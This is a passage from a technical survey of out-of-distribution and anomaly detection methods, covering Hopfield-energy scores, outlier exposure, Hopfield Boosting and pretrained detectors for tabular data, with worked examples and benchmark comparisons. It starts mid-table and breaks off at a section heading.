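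| SHE (β near 0) | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| β = 1 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| β = 10 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Highest similarity (β very large) | 1.00 | 0.87 |

SHE and total similarity at β = 1 both rank the unfamiliar input higher. Storing every example helps only if β is large enough for the closest ones to dominate the total.

### Test results and a variant in software

Zhang and colleagues evaluated SHE on nine OOD datasets and reported that it outperformed the best methods of the time. Moriai and colleagues later ran both detectors on networks trained with cross-entropy, also on nine OOD datasets. The table gives the average FPR95.

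| Training set and network | Softmax confidence | Energy of the logits | Hopfield energy | SHE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 34.19% | 15.25% | 7.41% | 7.41% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-34 | 37.74% | 14.81% | 6.41% | 6.43% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 38.65% | 16.79% | 9.70% | 10.00% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 77.07% | 70.67% | 35.70% | 35.61% |

Both detectors did much better than the two scores that use only the classifier's outputs, and averaging each class made almost no difference. Perhaps the features of each class formed a single cluster, so the mean lost little, or β may have been too small for individual examples to matter. The averages aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

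The OOD images in this test also seem unusually easy to detect. With the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, the energy of the logits accepted only 3% of the Places365 images, and Hopfield energy accepted 0.3%. In Sun and colleagues' experiment with the same type of network, the nearest-neighbour detector accepted 48% of Places365. Moriai and colleagues resized all images to 32 × 32 pixels, and differences in image preparation may explain part of the gap.

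Some software computes SHE differently. *SHE (Simplified Hopfield Energy) method*, a tutorial for the detection library oodeel, describes a version that takes the largest dot product over all the class means, regardless of the predicted class. This score is never lower than the original. If the classifier predicts "dog" but the features have a larger dot product with the cat mean, the original SHE gives a lower score, while oodeel's version doesn't reflect the disagreement.

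In one of the tutorial's two demonstrations, a classifier was trained on the digits 0 to 4, with 5 to 9 as OOD. The AUROC was 0.54, barely better than chance, even though the code took its ID test digits from the training images, which should have made the task easier. The other demonstration used CIFAR-10 as ID and house numbers as OOD, and reached an AUROC of 0.99 and an FPR95 of 4%. Neither tests Zhang and colleagues' method directly, because both combined features from several layers, and the CIFAR-10 one used three convolutional layers instead of the penultimate features. The results do fit the usual pattern that unknown classes in a familiar style are harder to detect than images in another style.

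### A resting point for unfamiliar inputs

Moriai and colleagues object that these detectors take their score from a network that cannot reject a query. If retrieval continues, every query ends up at a resting point associated with the training data, even one that resembles nothing in the memory.

In the cat-and-dog example, a single retrieval step turns the first cat and the unfamiliar input into the same vector, because both have attention weights of about 0.73 and 0.27 on the two stored cats. No score computed after that step can distinguish them. Moriai and colleagues observed a more gradual version of this with a CIFAR-10 network, using scene images as OOD inputs. The OOD images initially had higher Hopfield energies than the ID images, but by the fourth retrieval step the two groups were almost impossible to separate.

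The detectors avoid this problem because they compute the energy of the original query and never run retrieval. The problem matters if a system also uses the retrieved vector, for example to make its prediction, because nothing in that vector indicates that the match was poor.

Moriai and colleagues' solution changes the function that governs the memory, called its Lagrangian. In a modern Hopfield network this function is T. Their rectified Lagrangian is

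L = max(T − (log γ)/β, 0)

where γ is a positive constant. Retrieval follows the slope of L. If T is above (log γ)/β, the slope is the same as before and the network performs ordinary attention. If T is below that value, L is flat and the network returns the zero vector.

Suppose β = 10 and log γ = 5, which puts the cutoff at 0.5. The first cat has a total similarity of 0.93, so it retrieves a mixture of the stored cats as usual. The unfamiliar input has a total similarity of 0.23, so it goes to zero. A zero query has a similarity of 0 to all four stored examples. Its total similarity is (log 4)/10, or 0.14, which is also below the cutoff, so it stays at zero.

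Moriai and colleagues prove that if γ exceeds the number of stored vectors, this resting point exists for any set of them, and queries close enough to zero also go there. They also prove that the network behaves like an ordinary modern Hopfield network if γ is small enough. In a third theorem, they prove that a query's T is below the cutoff exactly when its probability density under a particular model is below a threshold.

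The third theorem is close to a restatement of the definition, because the model's density is proportional to Σ_i exp(β q·k_i) and so is low exactly when T is low. The theorem doesn't guarantee OOD detection, since it doesn't show that this density resembles the true density of ID features. Training adjusts the stored vectors so that each training feature can be approximately reconstructed from a stored vector that attention selects, which is different from maximising the density.

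The benchmark results provide little evidence about the new resting point, because Moriai and colleagues did not simulate retrieval in these tests. Without retrieval, their method ranks inputs by total similarity, and varying γ only moves the threshold. It differs from the Hopfield energy detector in its memory, which consists of 250 learned vectors shared by all classes instead of the training examples of the predicted class.

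With this small memory, the average FPR95 for the three CIFAR-10 networks, in the order of the earlier table, was 5.85%, 5.14% and 7.47%. These values are one to two percentage points lower than for Hopfield energy. On CIFAR-100 the average was 35.29%, with a standard deviation of 1.93 points over repeated runs, so the method had no clear advantage on that dataset.

The score T is probably close to the highest similarity. Moriai and colleagues scaled the features to length 10 during training and set β to 5. If the learned vectors have about the same length, similarities can reach about 100, while T can exceed the highest similarity by at most (log 250)/5, or about 1.1.

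### Moving features towards known classes

Retrieval might still improve detection if it moved ID features closer to their class than it moved OOD features to any class. Wang and Xiao (2026) tested a related idea in *Attraction—Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They represented each class by the length-1 feature vectors of a few training examples, and computed a query's affinity to each class by summing Gaussian functions of its distances to those vectors. The query then moved like a ball rolling through a landscape with a valley at each class, and its score was the highest class affinity it reached. This motion has the same purpose as Hopfield retrieval, which is to draw a query towards familiar patterns, but it is a different procedure.

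By construction, moving an input can never lower this score, but detection still gets worse if OOD inputs gain more than ID inputs. For example, an ID input might rise from 0.60 to 0.90 while an OOD input rises from 0.55 to 0.92, which reverses their order. If there are no ties, the change in AUROC equals the share of ID–OOD pairs whose order the motion corrects minus the share whose order it makes wrong.

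On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200, the motion raised AUROC by 0.1 to 0.8 percentage points. On the full ImageNet, it lowered AUROC by 1.6 points for near OOD and 3.1 for far OOD. These results use the best of three step counts, chosen in hindsight.

Wang and Xiao then moved each query only towards the class with the highest affinity, so that the motion matched the score. With the number of steps chosen on separate ImageNet data, AUROC on held-out ImageNet data rose from 71.8% to 72.9%. The same settings lowered AUROC in all nine runs on the three other datasets, with an average fall from 89.4% to 88.0% on CIFAR-10. None of the 20,205 queries tracked on those datasets changed its closest class, so switching classes can't explain the drop in AUROC.

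Their general theorem also applies to Hopfield retrieval. Suppose a fixed rule changes the scores so that one input no longer ranks above another it used to outrank. Then there are ID and OOD distributions for which the rule lowers AUROC. The proof takes the first input as the only ID input and the second as the only OOD input. Retrieval therefore can't be guaranteed to improve AUROC on every dataset, but it could still help on a particular one.

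Small changes affect AUROC only through pairs with nearly equal scores, because only those pairs can switch order. In a separate experiment, Wang and Xiao moved features slightly away from the nearest class mean. The average effect on the 5% of pairs with the closest scores correctly predicted whether AUROC would rise or fall in 14 of 15 runs. The average over all pairs predicted the wrong direction for three of the five combinations of dataset and network. All the AUROC changes were below 0.25 points. The check also requires sample OOD inputs.

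Wang and Xiao's tests without motion are more relevant to total similarity. If the Gaussians have the same width for every class, ranking inputs by their highest class affinity gives the same order as computing total similarity separately for each class and taking the largest value. The width corresponds to β. On ImageNet validation data with five stored examples per class, AUROC was 73.2% with a separate width fitted for each class and 87.1% with a shared width, which suggests using the same β for all classes.

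Replacing the five examples with their mean raised AUROC further, to 90.2%, and using the mean of twelve examples raised it to 91.2%. With so few examples, averaging probably removes more random variation than useful detail. The result may not hold for a memory with thousands of examples per class, where a query is much more likely to have a close match.

The same paper compares SHE with CTM, an older detector that scores a query by its highest cosine similarity to any class mean. SHE ranked near the bottom overall, and CTM had the higher AUROC on all eight benchmarks, including 89.5% against 81.5% for near OOD with CIFAR-10. Both store one mean per class, so the gap must come from how they compare the query with those means. CTM ignores vector length and considers every class, while SHE includes length and considers only the predicted class.

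## Training the detector with sample outliers

Most of the detectors described so far learn only from ID data. Their training doesn't teach the encoder to separate the known classes from anything else, so the encoder can give an unfamiliar input features like those of a known class, and no score can then be used to detect it. An alternative is to train with examples that belong to none of the known classes, as stand-ins for unknown inputs. These auxiliary outliers can improve detection a great deal, but how much depends on which ones the designer picks.

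### Outlier exposure

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, named this approach and tested it on images and text. The classifier trains on the sum of two losses:

L = L_CE + λ L_OOD

L_CE is the usual cross-entropy on ID examples, L_OOD is a second loss that involves the outliers, and λ sets its weight. In the original method, L_OOD compares the classifier's probabilities p_k for an outlier with equal probabilities for all K classes:

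L_OOD = −(1/K) Σ_k log p_k

With ten classes, this loss is lowest, at 2.30, when the classifier gives every class a probability of 10%. It rises to 4.15 when one class gets 91% and the others get 1% each. Training therefore makes the classifier less confident about the outliers, in the hope that this will extend to other unknown inputs. Liu and colleagues proposed a version that raises the energy of the outliers instead.

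Outlier exposure needs a large collection of outliers and at least some retraining, whereas a nearest-neighbour detector works with an already trained classifier. *Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection by Self-Distillation and Negative Sampling* (2022) points out that people have to remove any examples of the known classes from the collection. A fair test also requires different outliers from those used in training. *Learning Hyperspherical Time-Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) trains on outliers from far OOD datasets when it tests on near OOD, and on outliers from near OOD datasets when it tests on far OOD.

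The benefit of training with sample outliers varies widely. Wan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured it in *AOE* with ResNet-18 on the OpenOOD v1.5 benchmark. The table gives the average FPR95.

| Training set | OOD group | Softmax confidence, no outliers | Outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near | 48.2% | 19.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Far | 31.7% | 13.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | Near | 54.8% | 30.7% |
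| CIFAR-100 | Far | 58.7% | 54.8% |
| ImageNet-200 | Near | 54.8% | 52.6% |
| ImageNet-200 | Far | 35.4% | 35.2% |

Training with outliers more than halved the FPR95 on CIFAR-10 but made almost no difference on ImageNet-200. For far OOD on ImageNet-200, LogitNorm, a training method that uses no outliers, did much better, with an FPR95 of 25.3%. The choice of outliers may explain part of the large gain for near OOD on CIFAR-100, because the outliers and some of the near OOD test images both came from Tiny ImageNet, although their classes were different.

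### Two memories and a boundary energy

Outlier exposure as described so far does not use a memory of stored examples. Hopfield Boosting (Hofmann and colleagues, NeurIPS 2024) adds one, and uses total similarity to those examples both to train the encoder and to score new inputs.

The method keeps two memories, one of ID examples and one of auxiliary outliers. A small two-layer network on top of the encoder's penultimate features produces the vectors for both, and the method scales them to length 1. For a query q, let T_ID be its total similarity to the ID memory, T_out its total similarity to the outlier memory, and T_both its total similarity to the two memories combined. The boundary energy is

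E_b(q) = T_ID + T_out − 2 T_both

This formula is easier to read in terms of attention. Suppose the query attends to both memories at once, and let p be the share of its attention weight that falls on ID examples. Then

E_b(q) = (1/β) log[p (1 − p)]

The energy is highest at p = 0.5, where the query resembles the two memories equally, and falls as p approaches 0 or 1. Under the Gaussian density model described earlier, p is also the estimated probability that the query is ID, provided the memories are the same size and ID inputs and outliers are equally common.

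### Resampling and the joint loss

Most images in a large outlier collection look nothing like the known classes. Once the encoder can separate these, training on them improves it little further. Hopfield Boosting therefore samples difficult outliers more often, much as the older technique of boosting focuses on examples that are still hard to classify.

The probability of drawing an outlier is proportional to exp(β E_b), which equals p(1 − p). An outlier with p = 0.5 is thus about 25 times as likely to appear in training as one with p = 0.01. Each round of training has three steps:

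1. Draw 128 ID images at random and 128 outliers according to their current probabilities.
2. Use these two groups as the memories and all 256 images as queries. L_OOD is the average boundary energy of these queries. 

3. Add λ L_OOD to the classification loss, and update the encoder, the classifier and the small network together.

After each pass through the ID data, the method recalculates the probabilities. It fills the memories with 50,000 ID examples and 50,000 outliers and computes the boundary energy of 500,000 candidate outliers. The rest of the collection gets a probability of zero until the next update.

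Lowering the boundary energy pushes p away from 0.5, but the formula doesn't specify the direction. The memories determine it, because each query is also stored in one of them and has a similarity of 1 to itself. If all 256 vectors were at right angles to one another, then at β = 4 a query would give 59% of its weight to its own group, and training would increase that share. But an outlier that closely resembles the ID images can start on the wrong side of 0.5, and its own term in the loss then pulls it further towards those images.

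### The test score

At test time, the score is the difference between the two total similarities:

S(q) = T_ID − T_out

Suppose the ID memory holds a cat and a dog, the outlier memory holds a fox and a chair, and β = 10.

| Input | Similarity to cat, dog | Similarity to fox, chair | T_ID | T_out | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A typical cat | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.3, 0.0 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| A badly lit cat | 0.5, 0.0 | 0.1, 0.0 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.37 |
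| Another fox | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.9, 0.0 | 0.61 | 0.90 | −0.29 |
| Something unlike all four | 0.2, −0.3 | −0.2, −0.3 | 0.20 | −0.17 | 0.37 |

The fox has a higher total similarity to the ID memory (0.61) than the badly lit cat (0.50), so it would rank as more familiar on that score alone. Subtracting T_out corrects the ranking because the fox closely matches a stored outlier.

Each similarity in the last row is 0.3 lower than the badly lit cat's, but the two inputs get the same score. The score loses this difference because the overall level of similarity cancels in the subtraction, as it does in attention weights. Because βS equals log[p/(1 − p)], the score ranks inputs by p, the share of attention weight on ID examples. It is a form of label agreement with only two labels, "ID" and "outlier".

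Hofmann and colleagues found that T_ID alone gave reasonable results, but the difference did better. They suggest that the difference can help with queries that resemble neither memory. That seems plausible if the outliers are varied enough for most unfamiliar inputs to be closer to one of them than to any ID example but, as the example shows, this isn't guaranteed.

Each memory holds 50,000 examples at test time, so each input requires 100,000 comparisons. On an Nvidia Titan V graphics processor, the comparisons added 7.5% to the running time of ResNet-18 and 2.0% to that of the larger ResNet-50. Smaller memories also worked, but the AUROC on house numbers varied more with the random choice of examples. Changing the size of only one memory shifts the scores, so the threshold needs resetting. At β = 4, reducing the number of stored outliers from 50,000 to 500 raises a typical score by about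 (log 100)/4, or 1.15.

### Results against other outlier methods

For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the outliers came from a low-resolution version of ImageNet and the network was a ResNet-18. For the full ImageNet (ImageNet-1K), the outliers came from the larger ImageNet-21K, and training took four passes over the data with a pretrained ResNet-50. The table compares the average FPR95 with that of four other methods that use outliers.

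| Training set | Hopfield Boosting | POEM | DOS | Energy-based exposure | Original outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.92% | 2.28% | 3.38% | 3.73% | 5.84% |
| CIFAR-100 | 7.94% | 11.76% | 11.24% | 14.86% | 18.19% |
| ImageNet-1K | 36.60% | 50.74% | 54.71% | 51.60% | 60.17% |

POEM and DOS also select outliers near the boundary with the ID data. POEM samples a plausible linear boundary at random and picks the outliers closest to it. DOS groups the outliers into clusters and takes the same number from each to keep the selection varied.

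Hopfield Boosting had the lowest average on all three training sets, but not on every OOD dataset. With ImageNet-1K as ID, it accepted 44.6% of the Textures images, compared with 31.3% for POEM and 29.7% for energy-based exposure. Its largest advantage was on iNaturalist, a set of nature photographs, where it accepted 11.1%, compared with 45.4% for POEM. ImageNet-21K contains many plants and animals, so the outliers probably covered iNaturalist much better than they covered the close-ups of surfaces in Textures.

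The CIFAR-10 average is also flattering, but because two of the six OOD datasets, LSUN-Resize and iSUN, were too easy. Nearly every method had an FPR95 of zero on them, possibly because of resizing artefacts. None of the six was a near-OOD set such as CIFAR-100, so the result gives little evidence of how well the detector handles new classes whose images are similar in style to the training images.

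Training with outliers can also make the classifier less accurate. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 94.0% with Hopfield Boosting, 94.8% with the original outlier exposure and only 89.2% with POEM. Reducing λ from 0.5 to 0.1 recovered some accuracy, lowering the classification error from 5.98% to 5.02%, while the average FPR95 rose only from 0.92% to 1.08%.

### Where the improvement comes from

Hofmann and colleagues removed parts of the method one after another on CIFAR-10.

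| Version | Average FPR95 |
|---|---|
| Full method | 0.92% |
| Outliers drawn at random | 1.46% |
| Outliers drawn at random, no small network on top | 2.06% |
| No outlier loss | 50.40% |

The outlier loss accounts for almost all of the improvement. Weighted sampling, which gives the method its name, contributes about half a percentage point, and the average was lower than POEM's even without it.

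A second experiment separates the effect of training with outliers from the effect of storing them. It tests two variants of the Hopfield energy detector, which stores only ID examples. Adding an outlier memory to the score, without using outliers in training, gave an average FPR95 of 19.91%. Training with the original outlier exposure and keeping only the ID memory gave 2.72%. Outliers therefore help far more by changing the features than by serving as extra examples for comparison. Both figures favour the variants, because Hofmann and colleagues chose each variant's β on the test data.

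Of eight methods trained without outliers, PALM had the lowest average FPR95 on CIFAR-10, at 15.91%, and energy had 34.09%. Most of the gap between these methods and Hopfield Boosting comes from the outliers Hopfield Boosting trains on, so it isn't evidence that total similarity is a better score than theirs.

### Tests designed to expose weaknesses

Hofmann and colleagues also tested their CIFAR-10 model on three datasets that look obviously different from CIFAR-10: cartoon faces, simple geometric shapes and products at a shop checkout.

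| OOD dataset | Hopfield Boosting FPR95 | Energy-based exposure FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Cartoon faces | 0.6% | 4.0% |
| Geometric shapes | 40.8% | 62.6% |
| Checkout products | 4.1% | 18.5% |

The detector accepted two fifths of the shapes as in-distribution, even though a person would not confuse a plain triangle with a photograph of a truck. Both methods did poorly on the shapes, so Hofmann and colleagues suspect that training with outliers has a general weakness.

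The test score may be the cause. A plain shape may resemble neither the CIFAR-10 nor the ImageNet photographs, so a slight preference for one memory would decide the result. Comparing the score with T_ID alone on the shapes would test this explanation, but the paper doesn't report that comparison. The encoder could equally be the cause, if it gives the shapes features close to those of a known class.

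### How the choice of outliers limits the method

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) reports similar gaps. Outlier exposure improved detection on most benchmarks with new classes but not on handwritten digits, probably because digits differ so much from natural images. It also lowered accuracy by more than 10% on known classes in a changed style. Training a network to give low-confidence predictions on a wide range of images can evidently also lower its confidence on unusual examples of known classes.

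The detector can also learn the wrong distinction from the outliers. If they come from a different dataset, they may differ from the ID images in sharpness, colour or framing as well as in content. *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) warns that a model can overfit to such differences. It would then reliably detect images from another source but miss a new class photographed in the same way as the training images.

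Sample outliers can be uninformative when the unknown inputs differ from the training data only in small details. *Exposing Outlier Exposure* (2022) found that random natural images were not very informative for detecting subtle manufacturing defects. *BootOOD* (2025) raises the same concern about near OOD inputs in general, and avoids real outliers by constructing artificial ones from the ID features. This removes the need to collect outliers, but the designer still has to decide where in feature space to put the artificial ones.

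### Work from 2026

Two methods from 2026 improve on outlier exposure in ways that bear on Hopfield Boosting, although neither paper includes it in its comparisons.

The original loss trains the classifier to give every class equal probability on an outlier. Wan and colleagues object that this discards information, such as a school bus resembling a truck more than a cat. Their method, AOE, takes the classifier's own probabilities for the outlier, flattens them with a learned temperature and uses the result as the target. With CIFAR-10 as ID, this lowered near OOD FPR95 from 19.8% to 17.4%. The largest gain was with CIFAR-100, where far OOD FPR95 fell from 54.8% to 46.1%. On ImageNet-200, far OOD FPR95 fell only to 33.1%, well above the 25.3% that LogitNorm achieved without outliers.

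*Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Shen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) introduces RecOE, which uses two references, as Hopfield Boosting does, but stores no examples. RecOE learns one set of directions that describes how ID features vary and another that does the same for outlier features. It reconstructs a new input's features from each set and scores the input by the difference between the two reconstruction errors. An input counts as familiar if the ID directions reconstruct its features better.

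The ImageNet-1K results for RecOE and Hopfield Boosting come from different experiments and aren't comparable. RecOE had an average FPR95 of 36.32%, and Hopfield Boosting had 36.60%. POEM's average is 67.81% in Shen and colleagues' paper and 50.74% in Hofmann and colleagues', even though the OOD datasets have the same names and both papers use ResNet-50 with outliers from ImageNet-21K.

Comparisons within the RecOE experiments are more informative. With the trained network held fixed, scoring by the ID directions alone gave an FPR95 of 44.24%, and scoring by the outlier directions alone gave 39.05%. Scoring by the difference between the two errors gave 36.32%, which supports comparing an input with both groups. Training the encoder had a larger effect, as FPR95 rose to 46.78% when Shen and colleagues left the encoder unchanged and learned only the two sets of directions.

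On ImageNet-1K, RecOE, like Hopfield Boosting, does poorly on Textures. It accepted 55.1% of the Textures images but only 7.9% of the iNaturalist images. Mahalanobis distance on features scaled to length 1, which uses no outliers, did the reverse, accepting 5.7% of Textures and 50.2% of iNaturalist. A designer who expects both kinds of unknown input can't rely on outliers from ImageNet-21K to cover them.

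## Detectors for tables, product defects and text

A detector attached to an image classifier can use the classifier's features and the class labels of its training images, but a table of bank transactions usually comes with neither. The stored rows may be known only to be ordinary. If they all have the same label, label agreement is 1 for every input, and the detector has to use something other than classes to learn which differences matter.

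### FoMo-0D: pretraining on synthetic tables

In a table, each row is one example and each column is one feature. Researchers in this area call ID rows normal and OOD rows anomalies or outliers. They rarely have anomalies to test on, so they can't easily choose between detectors or tune settings such as k in a nearest-neighbour detector.

*FoMo-0D* (Shen, Wen and Akoglu, 2024) avoids this problem by training a transformer once, on synthetic tables, and leaving it unchanged afterwards. For a new table, the user gives the network the training rows as context and a row to test, and the network computes the probability that the test row is an anomaly in a single pass. The design follows TabPFN, a pretrained transformer that classifies table rows in the same way.

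Each synthetic table takes three steps:

1. Draw up to 5 clusters in up to 100 columns. Each cluster has a random centre, with coordinates between −5 and 5, and a random variance of up to 5 in each column.
2. Draw rows from these clusters and keep those within the most typical 90%. These are the ID rows.
3. Choose some columns at random, multiply their variances by five, and draw rows again from the same centres. Keep those outside the 90% region as anomalies.

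Each table has 5,000 in-distribution (ID) rows and 5,000 anomalies. During training, the network receives at least 500 ID rows as context and labels an equal mixture of other ID rows and anomalies. Generating a large table takes about 0.4 seconds, so Shen and colleagues also make new tables by multiplying existing ones by random matrices. This changes the columns but preserves Mahalanobis distances, so every row keeps its correct label. Training took about 25 hours on one graphics processor.

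FoMo-0D turns each row into one vector. Training rows attend to one another, and a test row attends only to training rows, so its result doesn't depend on which other rows are being tested. With 5,000 training rows, comparing every row with every other would take 25 million comparisons per layer. FoMo-0D reduces this to 5 million by using 500 learned vectors that collect information from the rows and pass it back.

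The attention weights still lose the overall level of similarity, but a transformer can recover it, because it adds the attention output to the row's own vector and later layers can compare the two. In the earlier example, with stored examples at positions 0 and 1, a query at position 1 retrieves a weighted average of 0.73, which is close to the query. A query at position 10 retrieves almost exactly 1, which is nine units away. Whether FoMo-0D works like this is unknown, since Shen and colleagues leave open which algorithm the network has learned.

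The FoMo-0D paper compares its detector with 26 others on the 57 datasets of the ADBench benchmark, ranking all the detectors by AUROC on each dataset. FoMo-0D's average rank was 11.9 (lower is better), against 9.0 for nearest neighbours with k = 5 and 7.6 for DTE-NP, a related method that also searches for nearest neighbours. The difference from nearest neighbours was not statistically significant (p = 0.11), which is only weak evidence that the two are equally good. DTE-NP was significantly better than FoMo-0D (p = 0.016). On the 42 datasets with at most 100 columns, the range covered in pretraining, no detector was significantly better than FoMo-0D.

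FoMo-0D avoids training and tuning on each new table, but at 7.7 milliseconds per test row it is slower per row than the detectors it competes with. On the largest dataset, nearest neighbours took 0.17 milliseconds per row after 1.4 seconds of preparation, so FoMo-0D finishes first only if there are fewer than about 190 rows to test. ICL, a neural detector that trains on each new table, needed 186 seconds of training and 0.01 milliseconds per row, so FoMo-0D is quicker up to about 24,000 rows.

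### Attention between rows and between columns

*MacrOData* (2026) suggests why FoMo-0D performs so much like nearest neighbours. FoMo-0D's synthetic anomalies are ordinary rows with extra Gaussian noise, a kind that distance-based detectors find easily. Other anomalies lie close to ordinary rows but break a relation between columns. For example, a height of 195 cm and a weight of 50 kg may each be unremarkable, but the combination is rare.

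*Beyond Individual Input for Deep Anomaly Detection on Tabular Data* (Thimonier, Popineau and colleagues, 2023) introduces NPT-AD, a method that trains a network on in-distribution rows to fill in hidden entries. The network's layers alternate between attention among rows, which finds similar examples, and attention among the columns of one row, which captures how the columns depend on each other.

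To test a row, NPT-AD hides some of its entries, has the network reconstruct them using the complete training rows as context, and measures the error. It repeats this for every combination of up to r hidden columns and averages the errors. A table with 10 columns and r = 2 requires 10 + 45 = 55 reconstructions per row, and wider tables require much more computation.

The score does not use the attention weights directly. Softmax makes even an unfamiliar row attend to some stored examples, but the information it retrieves from them should help little in predicting its hidden entries.

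Thimonier and colleagues used 31 datasets to compare NPT-AD with a transformer that attends only between columns and with Mask-KNN, which fills in hidden entries from the nearest training rows.

| Method | Relations used | F1 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Between columns | 57.4% | 83.0% |
| Mask-KNN | Between rows | 57.5% | 84.5% |
| NPT-AD | Both | 68.8% | 89.8% |

The threshold was set so that each method flagged exactly as many rows as there were anomalies, which makes F1 equal to the share of anomalies found. In practice, nobody would know the number of anomalies. AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, and it is also higher when both relations are used.

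Comparing inputs with training rows becomes less reliable if some of those rows are themselves anomalies. In a synthetic test, NPT-AD's F1 stayed near 100% while anomalies made up less than 2% of the training rows, but fell to just under 50% when they made up 10%. F1 fell much less for the transformer without row attention. Thimonier and colleagues suggest that contamination affects NPT-AD in two ways, because the network learns to reconstruct anomalies and can then also look up similar ones at test time.

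### Adding retrieval to an existing detector

NPT-AD builds row attention into every other layer. Thimonier, Popineau and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Augmented Deep Anomaly Detection for Tabular Data*, tried adding it to the column-only transformer as a separate module. After the encoder has produced a feature vector h for the incomplete row, the module retrieves training rows and mixes them in:

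h̃ = (1 − λ) h + λ · (average of the retrieved vectors)

With λ = 0.5, the row and its retrieved examples have equal weight. The mixture resembles ProtoAttend's, except that the output is a reconstruction instead of a class.

The choice of retrieval rule turned out to matter. The table gives averages over 31 datasets.

| Retrieval | F1 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.2% | 83.4% |
| Five nearest neighbours | 56.1% | 83.1% |
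| Ordinary dot-product attention | 55.7% | 83.1% |
| Attention by squared distance | 58.6% | 84.4% |
| Attention by squared distance, retrieving differences | 53.9% | 82.1% |

Only attention by squared distance helped. It passes the query and the stored rows through the same learned layer before comparing them, while dot-product attention uses a separate layer for each. The gain was far smaller than NPT-AD's, which suggests that alternating row and column attention throughout the network helps more than retrieving once at the end.

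A small synthetic experiment shows why the two relations complement each other. Each ID row has three columns. The second is a linear function of the first, and the third is a quadratic function of the second, plus noise. Type 1 anomalies follow the same functions but have values outside the usual range. Type 2 anomalies have an ordinary value in the first column but a different relation between the second and third.

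| Method | ID rows accepted | Type 1 found | Type 2 found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask-KNN | 93.0% | 100% | 77.3% |
| Transformer without retrieval | 91.4% | 78.5% | 100% |
| Transformer with squared-distance attention | 94.6% | 88.0% | 100% |

The transformer without retrieval can reconstruct many type 1 anomalies correctly, because the relation it has learned also holds for them. Retrieval helps detect them but is less reliable than Mask-KNN, perhaps because half of the mixture still comes from the row itself.

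### Newer pretrained detectors for tables

The pretraining approach can also detect anomalies that break relations between columns, if the synthetic data contain such anomalies. In *From Zero to Hero*, Ding, Wen and colleagues (2026) developed OutFormer, which is pretrained on two kinds of synthetic table in addition to FoMo-0D's clusters. In the first kind, columns are computed from one another through a random causal graph, and anomalies come from disturbing a value or breaking a link. The second kind uses copulas, which model the dependence between columns separately from each column's distribution, so an anomaly can break the dependence while each value stays plausible on its own.

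On these dependence anomalies, a network trained on the same kind had an AUROC of 0.994, one trained only on FoMo-0D's clusters had 0.862, and nearest neighbours had 0.849. However, simply mixing all the synthetic data lowered the network's average AUROC on the real tables in ADBench from 0.920 to 0.898. The new tables produced larger gradients, so the network learned too little from the old ones. Ding and colleagues raised the average to 0.926 by adjusting the mixture during training. They sampled more from categories where the network got some rows clearly right and others clearly wrong, and less from those that were uniformly easy or hard.

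The final OutFormer is also larger and averages its scores over 50 random selections of context rows and columns. Ding and colleagues compared it with 11 other detectors, including TabPFN-OD, which uses TabPFN to predict each column from the others and averages the errors.

| Detector | Average rank on ADBench | Average rank on over 1,500 datasets |
|---|---|---|
| OutFormer | 4.02 | 5.06 |
| TabPFN-OD | 4.74 | 5.39 |
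| Nearest neighbours | 5.05 | 5.41 |
| DTE-NP | 5.12 | 5.04 |
| FoMo-0D | 6.00 | 6.45 |

Ding and colleagues report p-values between 0.06 and 0.12 for OutFormer against its three closest competitors on ADBench, although they write that it significantly outperforms every other detector there. On the larger collection, OutFormer is level with those three by AUROC but significantly ahead of them by the area under the precision–recall curve, which depends more on how many of the highest-scoring rows are real anomalies.

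Two 2026 papers build on these networks. *FoMo X* adds signals that explain FoMo-0D's decisions, and *uLEAD-TabPFN* uses TabPFN to check the dependencies between columns.

A pretrained network can also serve only as an encoder. In *Adapting prior-data fitted networks for tabular anomaly detection*, Bershtman and Cohen (2026) store TabPFN's features for the training rows and score a new row by its average distance to the 50 nearest. Their first method, ZEN, repeats this with different subsets of the columns and gives a low trust weight to training rows that are far from their own neighbours. It divides each distance to a training row by that row's weight, which reduces the influence of suspicious rows. The average weight was 0.70 for anomalies hidden among the training rows and 1.16 for ID rows, so at these weights a distance of 1 becomes 1.43 for a hidden anomaly and 0.86 for an ID row. Their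 second method, FOCUS, also fine-tunes TabPFN briefly to pull the training rows towards a common centre.

The table gives the average AUROC on 47 ADBench datasets, with clean training rows and with training rows that include anomalies at each dataset's usual rate.

| Detector | Clean | Contaminated |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours on the original columns | 85.1% | 73.9% |
| Isolation Forest | 79.6% | 76.4% |
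| ZEN | 85.2% | 79.7% |
| FOCUS | 85.9% | 80.0% |

On clean data, plain nearest neighbours did almost as well as the new methods and had the best average rank of all 18 detectors. Contamination lowered its score by 11 points, a larger drop than for Isolation Forest, which scores rows by how quickly random splits separate them from the rest. TabPFN's features barely helped on their own. With contaminated data, they gave an AUROC of 74.1%, and most of the later improvement came from the column subsets and the trust weights. Pretrained features seem to matter far less for tables than DINOv2's did for images.

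Bershtman and Cohen also found that ADBench's official code mistakenly duplicates the rows of 12 small datasets before splitting them into training and test sets, so most test rows in those datasets have an exact copy in the training set. A detector that searches for close matches would look better than it is on such data. Bershtman and Cohen's own results avoid this problem.

### Product defects: from PatchCore to MRAD

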